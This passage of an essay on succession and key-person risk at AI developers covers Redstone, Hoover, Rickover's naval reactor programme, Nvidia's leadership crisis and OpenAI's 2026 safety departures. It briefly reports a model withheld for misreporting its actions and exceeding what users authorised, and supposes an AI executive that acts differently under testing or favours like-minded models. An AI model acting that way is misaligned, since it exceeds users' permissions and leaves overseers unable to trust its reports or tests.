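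Less than two weeks later, Redstone removed Dauman from the trust that would control National Amusements if Redstone died or became incapacitated. Dauman argued in court that Redstone was now incapacitated and that his daughter Shari was manipulating him, which she denied. Dauman had vouched for Redstone's mind while Redstone supported him and challenged it after Redstone turned against him. He may have been honest both times, since a man of 92 can decline a great deal in six months. The two sides settled in August 2016, Dauman left with about $72 million, and no court ruled on Redstone's capacity to control the companies.

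Viacom's directors could have ignored Redstone, but they couldn't take away his votes, and in June 2016 National Amusements moved to replace five directors. The trustees could have taken over only if somebody established that he was incapacitated, and the people best placed to do that were relatives and executives whose own positions depended on the outcome. CBS's directors tried to dilute the family's votes in May 2018, mainly to prevent a merger, and gave up that September. Redstone still had voting control when he died in August 2020, aged 97.

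If an AI developer were controlled the way Viacom was, an incapacitated founder, or whoever spoke for him, could choose the directors who oversee the release of dangerous models. The risk would be greater than at Viacom, whose films didn't affect anyone's safety. Meta is the closest match because one man holds a majority of the votes. At Anthropic, the other founders could outvote an incapacitated colleague.

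### J. Edgar Hoover's 48 years

Redstone's power came from ownership, whereas any president J. Edgar Hoover served under could have dismissed him. Hoover still ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and its predecessor until he died.

J. Edgar Hoover was 29 when he took over the Bureau of Investigation, later the FBI, in May 1924. Federal rules would have made him retire at 70, but President Lyndon Johnson exempted him indefinitely in May 1964. He died in office in May 1972, aged 77, of heart disease linked to high blood pressure. Biographers describe shorter working days and long afternoon rests in his last years, which his staff had no reason to make public. Nobody has established that his mind was failing, and his worst decisions began well before old age. In 1956, when he was 61 and had been in charge for 32 years, the FBI started COINTELPRO, a secret programme to disrupt political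 groups he considered subversive. The FBI later tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation.

Many people inside the FBI knew about the programme, and some helped to run it. William Sullivan, one of Hoover's most senior officials, had played a large part in the campaign against King. By 1971 Sullivan was openly criticising Hoover's leadership, and that autumn Hoover forced him out and had the locks on his office changed. Hoover's deputy, Clyde Tolson, was his closest friend and had been weakened by strokes. Congress rarely questioned the FBI's budget, let alone its methods.

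President Richard Nixon invited Hoover to breakfast in September 1971, intending to ease him out, but couldn't bring himself to do it. The next month he told aides that Hoover might bring the administration down with him. Hoover was popular with conservative voters, an election was approaching, and politicians had long suspected that he kept damaging files on them. Each president who kept Hoover also made him harder to remove, because the next would have to explain what had changed.

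The correction came from outside the FBI. In March 1971, burglars broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent the files they stole to newspapers. Hoover shut down COINTELPRO the following month. Congress later limited FBI directors to ten years in office.

The comparison is loose because an AI chief executive has no secret police. But a leader can become hard to dismiss for more ordinary reasons, such as the loyalty of staff and investors, and the formal power to do so may then go unused for years.

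### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers at the start of October 2026 is a case about whether employees feel able to pass on bad news, and to whom. It had nothing to do with ageing. Mikita Balesni was 27, Jasmine Wang 28 and Korbak 32, and there is no suggestion that any OpenAI leader was ill.

Before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak co-led a 2025 paper on the value of being able to read a model's *chain of thought*, the working it writes out before it answers. In August 2026, Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to build models that hide this working. He discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Korbak was the main technical contact for the non-profit METR when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

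On 1 September a news site reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. To find the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who was working on METR's investigation. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three. The three researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking anything.

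OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement of 9 October, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) printed in full, described a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' own account and said the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. According to KJZZ, OpenAI told the American broadcaster NPR that all three had broken the rules more than once. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information it says they mishandled.

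The three safety researchers OpenAI fired give different accounts of why. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says the company told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang was told that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for work, had asked the company to remove that access, and reported the sensitive message she later opened by mistake. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that he later said part of him hoped it was just a badly run investigation after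 an exhausting summer.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have legal reasons for withholding the details, and it has secrets worth protecting. Anthropic also tells its employees not to discuss model architectures with METR, even though METR's staff now work inside the company.

In a letter to OpenAI's directors and safety committees, the fired researchers said the company's handling of the dismissals had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They wrote that before the dismissals, staff could disagree openly about safety and the company encouraged them to consult independent experts. Korbak said former colleagues had reported now being afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. Wang worried that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors what was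 really happening.

This is second-hand evidence from people with a grievance, and OpenAI says its researchers argue about safety every day. Still, Morrison and Milliken's theory suggests that the dismissals could have this effect even if they were fair. Employees who don't know what the offence was have to guess which conversations are safe, and the cautious choice is to have fewer of them. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety groups. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz called those rules a key early test of whether the company meant what it said about openness.

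The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. It hasn't, and in November it announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. But assessors can miss a great deal if staff won't tell them where to look.

The dismissals also removed much of OpenAI's internal opposition. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who named three of the year's biggest safety developments at the company: the open letter on slowing down, the Hugging Face investigation, and the effort to keep models' reasoning readable across the industry. Wang, Korbak and Balesni had been central to them, and OpenAI dismissed all three people at 2 p.m. on the same day.

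## What happens when a key person suddenly leaves?

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much its safety decisions suffered when it dismissed Balesni, Wang and Korbak in October 2026, partly because people seldom leave at random. Boards dismiss chief executives in bad years, and executives resign during quarrels, so whatever goes wrong afterwards may have the same cause as the departure. Economists avoid this problem by studying illnesses and deaths, which mostly come at times unrelated to how an organisation is doing.

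### Illness and death as natural experiments

*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) matched the chief executives of 12,753 Danish companies to hospital records from 1996 to 2012. It compared each company's performance under the same chief executive in years with and without a hospital stay. A ten-day stay lowered operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average level. Ten days in hospital usually means far more than ten days away from work. Employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those who were never admitted.

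The same pattern could appear if a bad year at work made chief executives ill, or if they put off treatment until business was slow. Bennedsen and colleagues therefore looked separately at illnesses that doctors don't link to stress, and at the deadliest diseases, for which hardly anyone would delay treatment. The results were similar. When another senior manager went into hospital, the effect was about half as large as for a chief executive.

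The damage was greatest under younger and highly educated chief executives, in fast-growing companies with highly educated staff, and where power was concentrated, as in family firms and firms without a board. A frontier AI developer nearly fits that description. But INSEAD, Bennedsen's business school, describes the Danish companies as small and medium-sized, and a company with thousands of employees has more people who could step in.

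The result's implications for safety are less clear. Investment and growth slowed while chief executives were ill, and companies didn't hire or dismiss senior managers at an unusual rate. They seem mostly to have waited. At an AI developer, waiting is safe if the next release still needs somebody's approval. But if the launch is already scheduled and needs no further action, as at the imaginary Tarn, the model will be released while people wait.

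National leaders are a looser comparison, but studying them lets us check whether the effects of a leader's death depend on how much power the leader held. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They left out assassinations, which may reflect trouble in the country. For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with growth in the five years after, excluding the year of the death.

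If leaders made no difference, growth would change across these deaths about as much as it fluctuates anyway. Jones and Olken's measure, *J*, is the observed variation divided by the variation expected from ordinary fluctuations, so it should be about 1. It was 1.31. From that they estimated θ, the change in yearly growth when the quality of a leader rises by one standard deviation:

θ = √((*J* − 1)σ² / *T*)

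Here σ is the usual size of the yearly fluctuations, about six percentage points, and *T* is the five years on either side. The formula assumes that a successor's quality is unrelated to the predecessor's. The result is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which is a lot for one person.

Nearly all of this effect came from autocracies, where θ was 2.1 points. It was strongest in autocracies without a legislature or political parties. In democracies, the death of a leader had no detectable effect, but the sample included only about 22 such deaths and could easily have missed a modest one.

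The average change in economic growth after a leader's death was almost zero. China's growth rose from 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong to 5.9% afterwards, but growth fell in other countries and hardly changed in many. Neither the leader's age nor his time in office predicted whether growth would rise or fall. This is mild evidence against the idea that long-serving leaders have usually become worse than their replacements.

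The loss of a powerful leader makes economic growth less predictable, but not lower on average. For rare disasters, the same unpredictability can raise the average risk. Suppose a chief executive accepts a 0.5% chance of disaster at each release, and the successor is equally likely to be ten times more careful or ten times less. The successor would then accept a risk of either 0.05% or 5%, which averages about 2.5%, five times the old level. The average would stay at 0.5% if successors were equally likely to raise or lower the risk by the same number of percentage points, but a 0.5% risk can fall by at most half a point and can rise by much more.

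### Room for outsiders

Losing a key person sometimes helps. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. The study examined 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, half of them aged 61 or younger. It tracked the narrow subfields they had worked in and compared them with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

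After a star scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by scientists who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%. Because these outsiders already wrote most of the papers, their gain made up for the collaborators' loss within five years. The outsiders worked on the subfield's usual problems but drew on more recent research and cited the star less. Their extra papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

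Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep people out. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge them. But fewer newcomers arrived where the star's close collaborators controlled funding or publication, or where the subfield was tightly knit.

Both effects have a counterpart at an AI developer. The people who worked most closely with a departed safety scientist may get less done without her. A long-serving chief executive's departure may also make room for someone who questions an assumption that everyone else has long accepted. The second effect is less certain in a company than in a scientific field, because outsiders can enter a field by publishing but a company has to hire them. At Anthropic, a departed founder's former colleagues would have a large say in who got the job. Azoulay and colleagues also warn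 against applying their figures to fields where research needs huge teams and expensive equipment, as building frontier models does.

### Nvidia's eleven days without Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on, and ran it for 33 years. He resigned on 12 November 2026, after reports about his private life led the board to investigate whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. Nvidia had not publicly named a successor and had no clear plan for finding one, according to The Indian Express's *Who will lead Nvidia after Jensen Huang?* (2026). About 60 people had reported directly to him. That arrangement keeps a founder close to every part of the business but leaves no one else with a view of the whole.

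After Jensen Huang resigned, Nvidia's board made the finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive and began looking for a permanent one inside and outside the company. The board had never had a chair, so it also had to appoint one, Harvey Jones. Nvidia's shares fell by more than 14% early on the first day, as Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) reported.

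On 17 November Jones told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Six days later the board announced that it had brought him back by a unanimous vote and that the search was over. The directors said they were satisfied with Huang's candour and that information from senior government officials had convinced them his return posed no risk to national security.

Nvidia's board had also been under pressure to bring Jensen Huang back as CEO. More than 200,000 people signed an open letter supporting him, including about 10,000 whom the organisers identified as Nvidia employees, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026). President Donald Trump said his intervention had mattered, but Huang told staff it was quite wrong to say that Trump's pressure had brought him back. Jacob Bourne, an analyst, compared the reversal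 to Sam Altman's brief removal from OpenAI in 2023.

According to Jeong's *Jensen Huang rejects succession plan, sticks to founder-centric management at Nvidia*, Nvidia lost more than $1 trillion in market value during the eleven days. The loss may not be due to Huang's exit alone because, unlike a Danish chief executive's illness, his exit coincided with a possible spying case and questions about whether Nvidia's chips had reached China in breach of export controls. The shares rose by about a third in early trading on the day Nvidia announced his return, which suggests that his absence accounted for much of the fall, though the government's reassurance came out at the same time. Kress reported record revenue while she was in charge, but for a quarter that had ended in October, when Huang still had the job.

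Huang came back opposed to a formal succession plan. At his first staff meeting he argued that capable people already ran each division, and that grooming particular executives would create needless hierarchy. He has long believed that such grooming leads to favouritism. 정 (2026) reported in *젠슨 황, 전사회의 개최* that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, by contrast considers systematic succession planning at founder-led companies like Nvidia essential to national security.

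Huang's objection is a fair argument against naming an heir years in advance, because the heir has reason to please the founder and the executives who weren't chosen have reason to leave. It is a much weaker argument against naming someone to take over for a month in an emergency, since that person needn't be a candidate for the permanent job.

Another difficulty is that an acting chief executive who expects the previous one to return has good reason to leave that person's decisions alone. At an AI developer, those decisions could include a release date. At Nvidia, Kress reports to Huang again now that he is back. She had questioned how the company chose which AI customers to support with financial guarantees, and had roughly halved a proposed package of about $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre site in Ohio. In August Huang interrupted her presentation on the subject and compared her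 to a deer in the headlights, according to a Wall Street Journal account in finanzen.net's *NVIDIA-Aktie nach Achterbahnfahrt an der NASDAQ*.

Nvidia mainly makes chips, and its directors don't have to decide each month whether a new model might help somebody build a weapon. Its products follow a roadmap that Huang and his engineers set long before he left. Eleven days were too short to show whether Kress would have judged technical questions worse than Huang did, and a share price reflects expected profit anyway. The case is better evidence about preparation. Three of Nvidia's directors have served since 1993 and the board's average tenure is nearly 15 years, according to a Semafor report in IBTimes UK's *'Does Not Intend to Reinstate'*. The directors had plenty of time to decide what to do if Huang left, but when he did, they gave an answer on a Tuesday and reversed it the following Monday.

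### Who is left at OpenAI?

OpenAI has had a less dramatic year, but more of its senior people have left permanently. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left by mid-August 2026. Brad Lightcap, who had been there since 2018 and served as finance chief and operating chief, left that month. Denise Dresser announced her departure after eight months as chief revenue officer.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, was once regarded as Altman's second-in-command. She stepped down in July after being diagnosed with a chronic illness and became a part-time adviser. This was the most important change for succession because the obvious stand-in for the chief executive became unavailable before he did.

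If Altman left suddenly, Greg Brockman would take over, since he was already running OpenAI day to day by August and has known the company since it was founded. But OpenAI would be very vulnerable if both men left together, as they nearly did in 2023, when Brockman resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal. If Altman has designated Brockman to approve releases in his absence, the person approving releases would also be responsible for getting products out.

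Turnover has been just as high among the people who advise on safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had also left by mid-August, Bakalar after less than a year.

OpenAI has repeatedly changed its head of preparedness, who is responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, held the job from 2023 until OpenAI moved him to other research in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him and had left the role by spring 2025. OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025 and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. Scandinaro led the team for about five months, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed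 catastrophic model risks* (2026), and now works on the implications of AI that improves itself.

OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the team has been disbanded. Both say that separate senior researchers are responsible for biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

There are reasonable arguments for that arrangement. Warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten, and specialists who sit beside the engineers may notice problems sooner. The arrangement also makes the company less dependent on any one head of preparedness. But when no single team assesses all the risks, somebody has to combine the separate findings. That now appears to be Jain's job, so OpenAI may have become dependent on a different key person.

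So far the departures haven't visibly made OpenAI less cautious. It slowed the release of a model in early August because of its skill at cyberattacks and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, both within about three months of Heidecke's exit. This is evidence that caution at OpenAI doesn't depend on the people who left, but it is still early. In the subfields that Azoulay and colleagues studied, the effects of losing a star kept growing for years, and a safety team could rely on the habits and test methods of former members for some time.

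### Could an AI succeed Sam Altman?

In February 2026, Altman said that an AI should take over from him. He may have meant this mainly to express confidence in the technology, but OpenAI has published no other answer to who should succeed him, so the idea is worth testing as a plan.

An AI would have some advantages over Piers Lund, the imaginary successor at Tarn. It wouldn't have a stroke, and it could read all 400 pages of a test report. Before appointing it, directors could also test it on thousands of invented release decisions, far more than they could ask of any human candidate, and see whether it approved a model with a 1-in-200 chance of disaster.

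That last advantage disappears if the AI behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. Safety decisions often have to settle whether a model does this, so the board would have to trust tests of the AI candidate before appointing it to judge whether such tests can be trusted. OpenAI's experience since February isn't encouraging. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond what users had authorised, and a board would dismiss a human chief executive for either.

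An AI chief executive would also have a conflict of interest, because it would have to decide whether to release, restrict or withdraw other AI models, including its own replacement. It might decide fairly or favour models that share its aims, and the directors would have trouble telling which.

The plan would not end key-person dependence either. Somebody would still write the AI's instructions, choose when to update it and decide whether to overrule it. That person would hold much of the power that Altman holds today, possibly without the title or the scrutiny. The plan also doesn't cover emergencies. If Altman fell ill tomorrow, the directors would need to know which model was to take over, what it was allowed to do and who could switch it off. They would also need a human for his seat on the board, because Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, requires every director to be a natural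 person.

Altman has warned about losing human control of AI, and a company that handed its safety decisions to an AI would be deliberately giving up some of that control. OpenAI needs a person to make those decisions until someone can show that a sufficiently trustworthy AI would make them better than Altman does, which may one day be true.

### What a succession plan for safety needs

A succession plan for safety authority has to establish who may approve a dangerous model the day after the usual approver suddenly leaves. Published documents cover very little of this question, which is narrower than the ordinary succession question of who will run the company.

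| Part of the plan | Closest thing a leading developer has published |
|---|---|
| A named deputy | OpenAI allows a designated stand-in but doesn't name one |
| Written reasons for past decisions | Anthropic's risk reports, every three to six months |
| No release while the post is vacant | None known |
| A test of incapacity | None known |
| A way to judge a successor's commitment to safety | None known |

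Companies may have better plans than they make public. A developer could reasonably keep a deputy's name confidential, since rivals might try to hire her and anyone who wanted a release approved would know whom to lobby. It could still say publicly that it has a deputy, and give her name to the board and outside assessors.

The deputy needs to have done the work before taking over. At Tarn that would mean sitting in on every release decision, reading the full test reports and writing down her own verdict before hearing Ruth Okell's. Without such a deputy, if Okell is out of reach on 5% of days, Tarn has no qualified approver on about 18 days a year. With a deputy who is also out of reach on 5% of days, independently of Okell, that drops to about one day. It drops much less if they travel together or would resign over the same dispute.

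Even a good deputy will sometimes need to know why her predecessor decided as he did. Anthropic's risk reports help, but its specialists draft them for publication before the final decision. The reports are unlikely to mention that one test team habitually overstates its findings, or that the chief executive nearly said no. A useful private record would add who disagreed, which evidence mattered most and what would have changed the decision. Lawyers may dislike this, since a court can order a company to hand over its records after an accident. That risk is real, but a company that writes nothing down for fear of lawsuits will lose the reasoning when the person leaves.

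The simplest rule is to release nothing new while the post is empty, which prevents a launch from going ahead just because nobody stopped it. Anthropic's requirement that both Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report might have this effect if one of them were missing, but the company could also appoint a replacement immediately and proceed. A written default would remove the doubt. It should cover the start of large training runs as well as releases, but exempt repairs and model withdrawals so that a vacancy can't keep a dangerous fault in public use.

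The rule also needs a time limit, because without one, directors under commercial pressure would have a strong reason to fill the post with whoever was available. Thirty days would have covered Nvidia's whole crisis, and is shorter than the six weeks Amodei chose to delay a training run. After thirty days, the deputy could take on full authority until the board made a permanent choice.

All of this assumes that everyone agrees the post is vacant. They will if the leader is unconscious, but Sumner Redstone was conscious while his companies spent months in dispute over his mental capacity. Anthropic's Founder LLC could face the same problem, because its reported rules on departure don't mention illness.

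Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, added to the US Constitution in 1967, the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can declare the president unable to serve, and the vice-president takes over at once. If the president objects and they insist, Congress decides, and it takes a two-thirds vote of both houses to keep him from returning to his duties. The amendment leaves incapacity undefined, but it sets out who decides, how quickly, and what happens if the president disagrees.

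A developer could copy that structure. The independent directors would choose two doctors while the chief executive was well, and he would agree in advance to be examined by them if a majority of those directors asked. No executive who stood to gain his powers would have a vote. Because the transfer would cover only safety decisions and could be reversed within weeks, the directors could use a lower threshold than for dismissal. They might transfer those decisions if he could no longer explain the main findings of the latest risk report in his own words, whatever the medical reason.

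Judging a permanent successor is the hardest part. Every candidate to lead an AI company will say that safety matters, so it is better to look at what they did when safety meant losing money, such as whether they ever delayed a product that their bonus depended on. But many good candidates will never have faced such a choice, and those who did may have had a boss who made it for them.

Tarn's directors could also use the private record of past decisions to test candidates. They could give each candidate the test reports from ten old cases, without the outcomes, and ask for a decision with reasons. They would have learned before hiring Lund that he would approve the model with the 1-in-200 risk. A clever candidate would guess that the board wanted caution and answer accordingly, so the exercise works best when it includes some cases where holding the model back was a mistake.

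The directors also shouldn't score candidates' answers by how closely they match Okell's. Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers who did the most for a field were those who didn't build on the star's work, and a candidate who disagrees with a past decision may have seen something Okell missed. If the directors marked her down for disagreeing, they would end up choosing someone who would have approved Okell's last model as quickly as Okell did, in twenty minutes.

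## Do term limits, age limits and expiring votes help?

A succession plan determines who replaces a leader, but a leader nobody can dismiss can still choose when to leave. Companies and governments can remove that choice by setting a maximum term or a retirement age, or by making special voting rights expire. The closest precedent in safety work is the US Navy's reactor programme, which one man ran for almost 34 years and seven others have run since.

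### How Hyman Rickover made himself hard to replace

Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, founded the programme, called Naval Reactors, in 1948. It designs the reactors that drive American submarines and aircraft carriers, trains the crews and enforces its own safety standards. Rickover personally interviewed every officer candidate for nuclear training, and his representatives in shipyards and factories wrote him weekly reports that nobody else was meant to read. Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman, his third successor, told Congress in 2003 that from July 1949 Rickover received a copy of every recommended action before it went out (*Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*).

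Rickover also made sure that no successor was ready to replace him. In the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), an authorised history of the programme, Edward Beach, a submarine captain who had worked with Rickover, writes that each potential successor "was eliminated upon identification".

Rickover was formally subject to both an age limit and short terms. Navy regulations required him to retire in January 1964, but Congress prevented it. A few months later, President Johnson exempted J. Edgar Hoover from a similar rule. From 1964, Rickover needed a new appointment every two years, and he kept getting one for 18 years. His last presidential waiver of the retirement age ran out on 31 January 1982, just after he turned 82, as The New York Review of Books recounts. Navy Secretary John Lehman had refused to reappoint him, citing "actuarial" reasons.

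It is hard to say how far Rickover had declined by then. Beach, who admired him, thought he had become more irascible and unpredictable every year and took no account of his failing powers. The Los Angeles Times' *Once a Visionary, He Later Took On Reactionary Role* is harsher. It attributes his removal to feuds with defence contractors, meddling in other Navy programmes and arbitrary treatment of officers, and argues that the Soviet navy had overtaken the Americans in most areas of nuclear submarine technology. To the related charge that Rickover blocked better reactors, Duncan replies that Rickover's engineers had studied the alternatives and found them worse, and that other navies and most civilian power stations settled on the same type. These are complaints about temper, politics and innovation, and they are much weaker evidence that his judgement of reactor safety had got worse.

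### What the Navy wrote down

In the autumn of 1981 the Navy asked Admiral James Watkins to prepare the handover from Admiral Hyman Rickover. Watkins and Bill Wegner, Rickover's former deputy, consulted Rickover's allies in Congress. Rickover refused to discuss the handover with them because he thought that talking would look like consent. Watkins told the story in a speech reprinted in the Naval Submarine League's *In Honor of Admiral Hyman George Rickover* (1998). He and Wegner wanted to stop anyone from weakening Rickover's standards after he left. The White House, tired of Rickover's attacks, was ready to sign almost anything that would speed up his departure.

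The result was Executive Order 12344, which President Ronald Reagan signed the day after Rickover retired. Under the order (Reagan Library, 1982), the director serves eight years, and the secretaries of energy and the navy can shorten or extend the term only if both agree. The director must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion. He sets and enforces the safety standards, has a say in who operates the reactors, and can go directly to either secretary.

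Navy officers usually change jobs every few years, so the eight-year term protects a director from early removal as much as it stops him from staying for decades. Congress put the order into law in 1984 and re-enacted it in December 2025, to remain in force "until changed by law", according to the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025).

The order couldn't transfer Rickover's judgement, but training and written records preserved some of it. By 2003 a new engineer at headquarters took an introductory course lasting several months, spent two weeks at a working reactor, studied nuclear engineering for six months and then watched work at a shipyard for three weeks. Staff put every recommendation in writing, along with who agreed and who dissented. NASA (2003) compared the programme with its own and found that the naval programme's critical decisions needed the agreement of all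 the relevant technical managers as well as the programme manager. If nobody disagreed, management had to make sure somebody argued the other side. At the imaginary Tarn, Ruth Okell left her successor no comparable training, records or decision rules.

Some of Rickover's personal methods also survived. In April 2026 the current director told senators that he still interviewed hundreds of officer candidates himself (Houston 2026, *Statement of Admiral William Houston*). The programme still depends heavily on whoever is director, but no longer on one particular person.

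The eight-year limit also applies only to the director, so a new director inherits experienced staff. When Rickover left, his hundred most senior people had spent an average of 15 years in the programme, and nearly all the senior staff he had chosen were still there two years later. By 2003, according to Bowman, the senior managers who reported to him averaged more than 25 years. By contrast, OpenAI's most recent head of preparedness led his team for about five months.

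### Did safety suffer after Rickover left?

The programme measures its experience in *reactor-years*, where one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

| Date | Miles travelled on nuclear power | Reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| January 1982 | 49 million | 2,300 |
| July 2003 | 128 million | 5,400 |
| 2009 | 139 million | 5,900 |
| April 2026 | 179 million | Not stated |

NNSA, the government agency that oversees the programme, wrote in 2009 that there had never been a reactor accident. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) gives the mileage for 2026 and describes the safety record as unmatched. Almost three-quarters of the miles have come since Rickover left.

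The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, both while Rickover was in charge, and it counts neither as a reactor accident. Nearly all of these figures come from the programme or its supporters. However, *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) says the Environmental Protection Agency has tested American harbours independently and got results consistent with the Navy's.

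A record with no accidents is also consistent with a considerable change in safety. If the chance of an accident in each reactor-year is *r*, the chance of none in *n* reactor-years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. That falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so a higher rate is unlikely. This upper limit is about 1 in 770 for the 2,300 reactor-years under Rickover and 1 in 1,200 for the 3,600 from his retirement to 2009. The Navy had 103 reactors in 2003, so at a rate of 1 in 1,200 it could expect an accident about every 12 years.

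The record therefore makes it very unlikely that standards collapsed, but the true risk could have doubled from a low level without anyone being able to tell. The record is better evidence for the modest claim that a safety organisation can survive the departure of an extremely dominant founder if most of his staff stay and his successors keep the authority he had. This would be harder for an AI developer, because a safety team's knowledge of AI models goes out of date much faster than knowledge of naval reactors. The Navy still uses the type of reactor that Rickover chose in the 1950s.

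### A limit doesn't guarantee a full term

Three of the six directors who have left since Rickover served for eight years, according to NR-HA's *History of Naval Reactors*. Another, John Richardson, left after three years to become head of the Navy. His successor, James Caldwell, stayed into a ninth year. The Senate took about six months to confirm Houston as the next director because one senator was blocking all military promotions over an unrelated policy, according to Defense Daily's *Houston Confirmed By Senate To Lead Naval Reactors*. A known end date gives an organisation time to prepare a successor, but it doesn't ensure that the successor is appointed on time.

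The FBI's term limit has worked less smoothly. In 1976 Congress limited the bureau's directors to a single ten-year term, so that nobody could repeat Hoover's 48 years. Congress also wanted to give directors some independence by making their term longer than a president can normally serve. Of the seven directors from Clarence Kelley to Christopher Wray, only Robert Mueller reached ten years. Congress passed a special law in 2011 to give him two more, and he left when they ended.

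The limit has therefore worked well as a cap on tenure, but it has given the director little protection because the president can still dismiss him. Bill Clinton dismissed William Sessions in 1993, and Donald Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017. Wray resigned in January 2025, after Trump made clear that he would replace him.

Mueller's extension was less dangerous than Rickover's reappointments because Congress had to make a one-time change to the law for one named person, while Rickover needed only another routine renewal. Waivers are most useful to the leaders that limits are meant to remove, since a leader who has been in charge for decades has had time to gain allies.

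### Limits for directors

The UK Corporate Governance Code lists more than nine years on a board among the circumstances that may compromise a director's independence. The director can stay, and the company can still consider her independent if it explains why. If the Code applied to Nvidia, three of its directors, who joined in 1993, would have needed such an explanation since 2002.

Nine years is close to a figure in *Zombie Board*, by Huang and Hilary. They found that company value, like the quality of decisions, rose and then fell as outside directors' average tenure increased, and an early version of the paper put the peak at about nine years. To check that tenure was the cause, they looked at companies where an outside director had died suddenly. Share prices tended to rise if the death moved the board's average tenure towards the best level, and to fall if it moved the average further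 away.

But the study looks at a board's average tenure, while the code applies to each director's. If a board replaces its members at regular intervals and nobody stays beyond nine years, the average at any moment is about four and a half years. To average nine, directors would have to stay for up to 18 years. The research therefore gives little support to a strict nine-year limit, and the code's softer test is easier to defend.

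Limits on directors can backfire if the chief executive has no limit. By his ninth year, a strict nine-year rule would have removed every director who joined before him, just when his judgement may be getting worse. Coles and colleagues found that these directors were the most watchful. This problem does not arise at Meta and Anthropic, which have no directors who predate the chief executive.

### Retirement ages

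American companies usually can't make people retire because of their age, since federal law protects workers aged 40 and over. But a company can make an executive retire at 65 if she has held a top policymaking post for the previous two years and will receive a company retirement benefit worth at least $44,000 a year. An AI developer could therefore set a retirement age for its chief executive.

Boards often abandon these rules when they are about to take effect. Merck, a drug company, dropped its retirement age in 2018 so that its chief executive, Kenneth Frazier, could stay past 65. In 2021 Boeing raised its retirement age from 65 to 70 for its chief executive, David Calhoun. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new Boeing 737 in flight, and two months later Calhoun announced that he would leave. Boeing's quality problems began before his extension and can't fairly be blamed on it,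 but the board had given up a deadline that would have forced it to look for a successor.

A retirement date can also change what a leader does beforehand. Jenter and Lewellen (2015), in *CEO Preferences and Acquisitions*, found that companies were much more likely to be taken over when their chief executive was close to 65. The buyers paid normal premiums, so shareholders didn't lose out. At an AI developer, a leader about to retire might agree to sell to a company with weaker safety rules, and a good price would make the harm to safety harder to notice.

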